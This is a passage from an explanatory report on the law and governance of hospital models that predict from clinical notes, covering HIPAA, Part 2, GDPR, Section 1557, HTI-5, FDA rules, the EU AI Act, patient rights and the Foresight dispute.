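5. Change stated race, names, ZIP codes, insurance and stigmatising phrases, one at a time, in a few hundred notes. Repeat each run, measure the noise and count the changes in each direction.
6. Probe the notes and the output for race. Then remove the social history and any judgemental wording, wherever they appear in the record, and repeat step 4.
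7. If the model can write text, or if notes or the model will leave the hospital, run the memorisation and re-identification tests.
8. Run the model for several months without showing staff the scores, and check its predictions against what happened.
9. Name someone with the authority to switch the model off. Repeat steps 4 and 5 whenever the model, the note template or the use of the score changes.

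## What the law requires and who decides

No American or European law deals specifically with prediction from clinical notes. Privacy, civil rights, medical device and software rules determine whether a hospital may use the notes in a model and whether it must audit that model for racial disparities, such as missing more Black patients than White ones when predicting readmission. US privacy law depends largely on who holds a record and why, while EU law depends more on what the information reveals about a person.

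### May a hospital use notes to build a model?

HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records without patients' permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations". Operations include quality improvement and case management, so they usually cover a hospital that builds a readmission model for its own wards. The hospital must limit the data to the minimum necessary, so a privacy officer can ask why the model needs ten years of social-work notes. If the project mainly aims to produce generalisable knowledge, it counts as research and needs either the patients' written authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

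An outside company can process the notes under a contract that limits what it does with them. If the contract allows the company to de-identify the notes, it can reuse the de-identified text, because HIPAA no longer applies to it. Jiang and colleagues point out that HIPAA allows hospitals to sell de-identified notes as well as share them. HIPAA gives patients no right to refuse. Jiang and colleagues want researchers to do more than the law requires.

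A hospital can't send a life insurer identifiable notes unless the patient signs an authorisation, but the insurer can refuse to consider an application without one. The law therefore only partly supports the argument from confidence, that what a patient tells a nurse should stay within that patient's care.

**Psychotherapy notes** have stronger protection, but the category covers only notes that a mental health professional makes about what a patient said in a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. Diagnoses, symptoms, treatment plans, progress summaries and prescriptions do not count. Using psychotherapy notes requires the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions such as the therapist's own use for treatment. If a therapist types an account of childhood abuse into an ordinary progress note, the account loses this protection, and an extraction program can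 process it with the rest of the note.

A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers substance-use records from federally assisted programmes that offer addiction treatment. "Drinks two beers a day" in the invented note is ordinary health information, but Part 2 would probably apply if a counsellor in the hospital's addiction clinic had written it. Until recently, these programmes needed a fairly specific consent for most disclosures. A 2024 rule, which programmes had to follow by February 2026, lets a patient sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. Counselling notes that a clinician keeps separate still need their own consent, and nobody may use the records against the patient in court without consent or a court order.

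The 2024 rule also lets a hospital that receives these records store them with its other records. This is convenient for doctors, but a developer who later assembles training data may be unable to tell which sentences came from the addiction clinic. It is also unclear whether the ban on using the records in court would cover a risk score that a model calculated partly from them.

### European law and inferred facts

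Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of data on health, ethnic origin, religion, sex life and several other matters unless an exception applies. Everything in a clinical note counts as health data, so the hospital needs an exception for the whole note. The main exceptions that could apply are the provision of care, scientific research with legal safeguards, and the patient's explicit consent. Building a model and using it on patients are different purposes, so an exception that covers one may not cover the other.

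The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 to include facts that someone could infer. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In a 2024 case, it treated a pharmacy's online orders as health data even though a customer might have been buying the medicine for someone else.

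These rulings matter most for a model's outputs and for data outside the notes. If a model infers depression from a note that the man with heart failure cried about work, that inference is sensitive data even if it is wrong. A list of missed appointments might also be sensitive data. The rulings set no threshold for how likely an inference must be before Article 9 applies, and if any faint correlation were enough, almost every dataset about people would be covered.

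The European Health Data Space, a regulation that took effect in March 2025, will make health data easier to reuse. From March 2029, holders of health data will have to make most kinds available to researchers and developers who get a permit. The categories include data on socio-economic and behavioural influences on health, and the permitted purposes include training algorithms. Permit holders will work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. They may not use the data to make decisions that harm a person or to set insurance terms, a ban that goes further than anything in HIPAA.

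Patients will be able to opt out of this reuse without giving a reason, and to change their minds. Countries may override the opt-out for certain public-interest purposes. If people with stigmatising histories opt out more often, the data used to build models would underrepresent them.

### Must a hospital look for discrimination?

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that Medicare payments now count as federal money, so the law covers nearly every hospital. Its rules for decision tools, published on the government's eCFR website as *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), apply to any "tool, mechanism, method, technology" that supports clinical decisions, which includes paper checklists as well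 as language models. This text was still in place in July 2026.

The rules apply to organisations funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to the department's own programmes and to the insurance exchanges. Section 1557 itself still prohibits discrimination in veterans' hospitals, which belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), but the rules' detailed duties do not seem to apply to REACH-VET, the VA's suicide prediction model.

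The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits hospitals from discriminating through the use of such tools. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure" one of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. These two duties have applied since May 2025.

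A model that uses clinical notes is hard to place in this scheme, because free text can reveal race without measuring it. How the scheme applies depends partly on how the model uses the notes.

| Input | Does it "measure" a listed characteristic? |
|---|---|
| The whole note | Almost certainly. "58-year-old man" states age and sex |
| A field for depression or heart failure | Probably. The definition of disability includes a record of an impairment that substantially limits a major activity |
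| A field for housing or cost of medicines | Not on a literal reading |
| A ZIP code or a request for an interpreter | Arguable. Each can stand in for race or national origin |
| An embedding of a note without age, sex or race words | Arguable. A probe might recover race, but no single number measures it |

Most models that read notes would come within the duty to identify, though often because of age, sex or disability rather than race. A hospital that identifies a model because it uses age may still have to deal with any racial gap, because the third duty refers to the risk of discrimination "resulting from the tool's use" without mentioning the characteristic that brought the tool in. A hospital could argue for a narrower reading, and a developer could try to avoid the duty by removing age, sex and diagnoses from the model's inputs. The general prohibition would still apply, but the hospital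 would then have no explicit duty to check the model for discrimination.

"Reasonable efforts" is also vague. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. HHS also treated patient scheduling as outside the definition. The duty to identify and mitigate therefore doesn't cover a model that double-books patients who are likely to miss appointments, even though such a model can make Black patients wait longer.

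Proxy discrimination, which is usually unintentional, poses a harder problem. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that private citizens cannot sue over unequal effects alone under the main federal law against race discrimination in funded programmes. Government agencies could still act on such effects, but an executive order in April 2025 told them to give these cases low priority. A Black patient who gets less pain relief because a model learned from biased prescriptions may therefore have trouble finding anyone to enforce the law. EU and British equality law treats unequal effects as indirect discrimination, which is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it.

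Correcting an unfair model carries legal risk too. Checking its errors by race is safe, but setting a different cutoff for each race uses race to decide who gets care, which a court could see as intentional discrimination. The Section 1557 rules encourage hospitals to take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome unequal access. Using better labels, relying on pharmacy records instead of the term "non-compliant" in notes, or phoning everyone who might need help would fit that description more safely than separate cutoffs.

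### Must anyone disclose what the model reads?

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required developers to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool in a certified product. Among these facts, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists who built and paid for the tool, whom it was meant for, its training data, how well it performed and its known risks. Developers also had to manage those risks.

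ONC has now reversed this with a new rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule removes both the disclosures and the duty to manage risk (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC's proposal, also titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule cut only 14 but still removed the AI disclosures.

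According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other regulators were responsible for the safety of algorithms. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some replied that the actual readers were the hospital staff who buy and check software. This is a good answer to the first argument, because a committee choosing between two products can use a summary of training data even though a nurse on a night shift has no use for one.

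For clinical notes, though, the former rule had two gaps. Developers had to report whether a tool used social determinants of health, but only "as expressed in" a federal data standard, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025). That standard describes structured data, so a developer whose model picked up "sofa since March" from a nurse's sentence could arguably have answered no. The rule also covered only tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, according to the undated version of ONC's *Decision support interventions*, so a model that a hospital built for itself had no label.

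Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 in the purchase agreement and again at every update. A hospital buying a model that reads notes should also ask which note types the model reads, whether it reads copied text, whether the developer tested it with stigmatising wording, and whether the supplier keeps any of the text. Small hospitals have less power than large ones to insist on answers, which is a good argument for a federal rule.

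Medicare's trial of AI shows that outside checks depend on a record of each stage of a decision. The programme, WISeR, uses AI from six companies to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The companies earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports, from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of 38 percentage points).

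### When a model counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease, but Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption requires, among other things, that the software advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A tool that displays "cannot afford diuretic" and the sentence it came from has a good chance of qualifying. A tool that shows only a score computed from an embedding probably would not qualify, because the doctor cannot review the basis for the score.

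In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly, especially for software that gives a patient's risk of a particular condition. In January 2026 it relaxed that view and said it would not enforce the device rules against some tools that give a single recommendation, if the clinician can still check the reasoning. *Nonalgorithmic* points out that many tools inside health records fall outside FDA review, which leaves Section 1557 as their only federal safeguard.

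The EU's AI Act classifies systems by what they are for. Its high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who qualifies for public services such as healthcare. The same housing information extracted from clinical notes could therefore be subject to strict requirements in a triage system and few in a program that books transport. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals that use these systems must monitor them and assign trained staff to oversee them.

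An audit for racial bias needs data on race, which Article 9 of the GDPR restricts. Article 10(5) of the Act lets the developer of a high-risk system use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. The developer must secure the data, restrict access, keep it from other organisations and delete it once the bias is corrected. The exception doesn't help where the data were never collected, and many European hospitals do not record ethnicity. As adopted, it also covers only developers, so a hospital that wants to audit a model it has bought needs another legal basis.

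The Act set start dates of August 2026 for the listed uses, such as triage, and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed extending the exception for bias checks to organisations that use AI systems. The GDPR applies regardless of these dates. Hospitals signing contracts should check the dates in the current text of the Act.

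### What a patient can do

American patients can read most of what clinicians write about them. Psychotherapy notes are the main exception to their right of access. Rules under the Cures Act prohibit hospitals from blocking access to electronic health information, with exceptions such as preventing harm. The rules have covered nearly the whole record since October 2022. HTI-5 leaves them unchanged, though Vaidya reports that ONC has put off decisions on revising them.

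Under HIPAA, a patient who finds "non-compliant" in his notes can ask the hospital to amend the record. The hospital has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. It can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete, or if another organisation wrote it. The patient can then file a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must attach when it discloses the disputed entry. Facts such as "lives alone in own apartment" are fairly easy to correct this way, but judgements are much harder because the doctor may believe they are accurate.

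Even a successful correction request doesn't delete the original words. The hospital links the correction to the original entry, and copies in later notes may stay unchanged. A person reading the entry sees both, but a program that counts words will still count "non-compliant". If the hospital extracts named fields, it can mark the corrected value so that the next overnight run doesn't overwrite it.

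Correcting a patient's note does not change a model already trained on the old version. HIPAA's right of amendment covers records that the hospital uses to make decisions about the patient. A stored risk score probably qualifies, so the patient can ask to see it, but the model's weights are not a record about the patient. One corrected note among 300,000 would hardly change the weights anyway. The error matters much more when the model uses the note to score this patient, so the correction has to reach that input.

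The US Federal Trade Commission has made some companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, but it did so through enforcement action, not at one patient's request. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a developer to retrain or delete a model in serious cases. This gives patients in Europe grounds to complain to a regulator, but no practical way to have one sentence from their notes removed from a model.

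The right to object is also stronger in Europe. An American patient may ask a hospital not to use his record for its operations, but the hospital can usually say no. Under the GDPR, patients can object to many uses that do not rest on their consent, and the hospital must then show good reasons to continue. Article 22 also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can be such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. By analogy, a transplant committee that almost always followed a model's score could not avoid the rule just because its members had signed the form.

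### The Foresight dispute

In England, a dispute arose over permission to use patient records to train Foresight, a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones. In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced a national version of the model. They trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment on de-identified records covering about 57 million people. Some of the records came from general practices, which had supplied them for pandemic planning and research.

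The doctors' bodies that represent general practitioners (GPs) on IT matters said they had not known that GP data were being used for an AI model, and they questioned whether COVID-19 research could justify it. NHS England paused the project in June 2025. The data included patients who had used the national opt-out, because the opt-out does not apply to de-identified records.

The national model used coded events such as diagnoses and admissions, and no free text. An earlier version of Foresight, published in 2024, did use notes. It learned from medical concepts that software extracted from MIMIC and from the text of records at two London hospital trusts.

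The dispute therefore provides no evidence about how risky notes are. Nobody showed that the model had leaked a record or harmed a patient, and supporters could reasonably say that the secure environment had worked as intended. But the GPs had agreed to one use of their patients' data and then found it being used for what they considered a different purpose. A hospital that turns a readmission project into a general-purpose model could face the same complaint from its own social workers, whose notes contain far more than codes do.

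### Decisions left to the hospital

Much of this law sets limits, and a hospital must decide what to do within them, including which notes a model may read. The table gives sensible defaults for an American hospital that wants to offer patients help after discharge.

| Notes | Legal position | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Separate psychotherapy notes | Authorisation needed | Exclude |
| Notes from the addiction clinic | Part 2 consent needed | Exclude unless the hospital can track consent |
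| Other mental health notes | Ordinary HIPAA rules | Exclude accounts of trauma; include needs the patient wants help with |
| Social workers' notes | Ordinary HIPAA rules | Extract named fields only |
| Patients' messages | Ordinary HIPAA rules | Exclude until the hospital has told patients |
| Remarks about relatives | Ordinary HIPAA rules for the patient's record | Exclude, since the relative has no say |

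A suicide model that excludes addiction notes may miss people at high risk. A hospital that wants to use these notes in such a model should ask patients for consent and compare results with and without the notes.

HIPAA usually doesn't require hospitals to get patients' consent to use notes for operations, and asking every patient about every model would be impractical. Hospitals could still tell patients in plain language which models use their notes, and let them opt out where the prediction isn't essential to care. They can reserve direct requests for consent for facts that could lead to punishment or a report to the authorities. Were and colleagues recommend involving the affected communities before, during and after a model's introduction, and training them to evaluate it. They also suggest settling conflicts between groups by consensus. Reaching consensus may be slow, and a panel of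 volunteers is unlikely to include the people described most harshly in notes, so the hospital would have to look for them.

Hospitals should decide separately who can access extracted fields, because these fields are so easy to search. A court can order a hospital to produce records, and these could include a patient's immigration status, which some programs already extract. A hospital should not create this field without a clear use for it, and should log who looks up the sensitive fields it does create.

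Under Section 1557, a hospital is responsible for how it uses a tool, whoever built it. A doctor who follows bad advice from a tool can face a malpractice claim, and the hospital's contract with the supplier may prevent it from recovering the cost. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes developers liable for defective software, as manufacturers are for other products, although a patient would still have to show a defect and an injury. Section 1557 already requires covered organisations with 15 or more staff to name a coordinator. That person could have the power to switch off a model, provided that the hospital gives them technical help.

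If a hospital has discriminated, HHS can order it to make amends to people who would have been in a programme had the discrimination not occurred. If the hospital used a model to choose who got a nurse's visit, these are the patients who missed a visit because the model scored them too low. The hospital can find them only if it has kept every score, the version of the model and notes that produced it, and a record of what staff did next.
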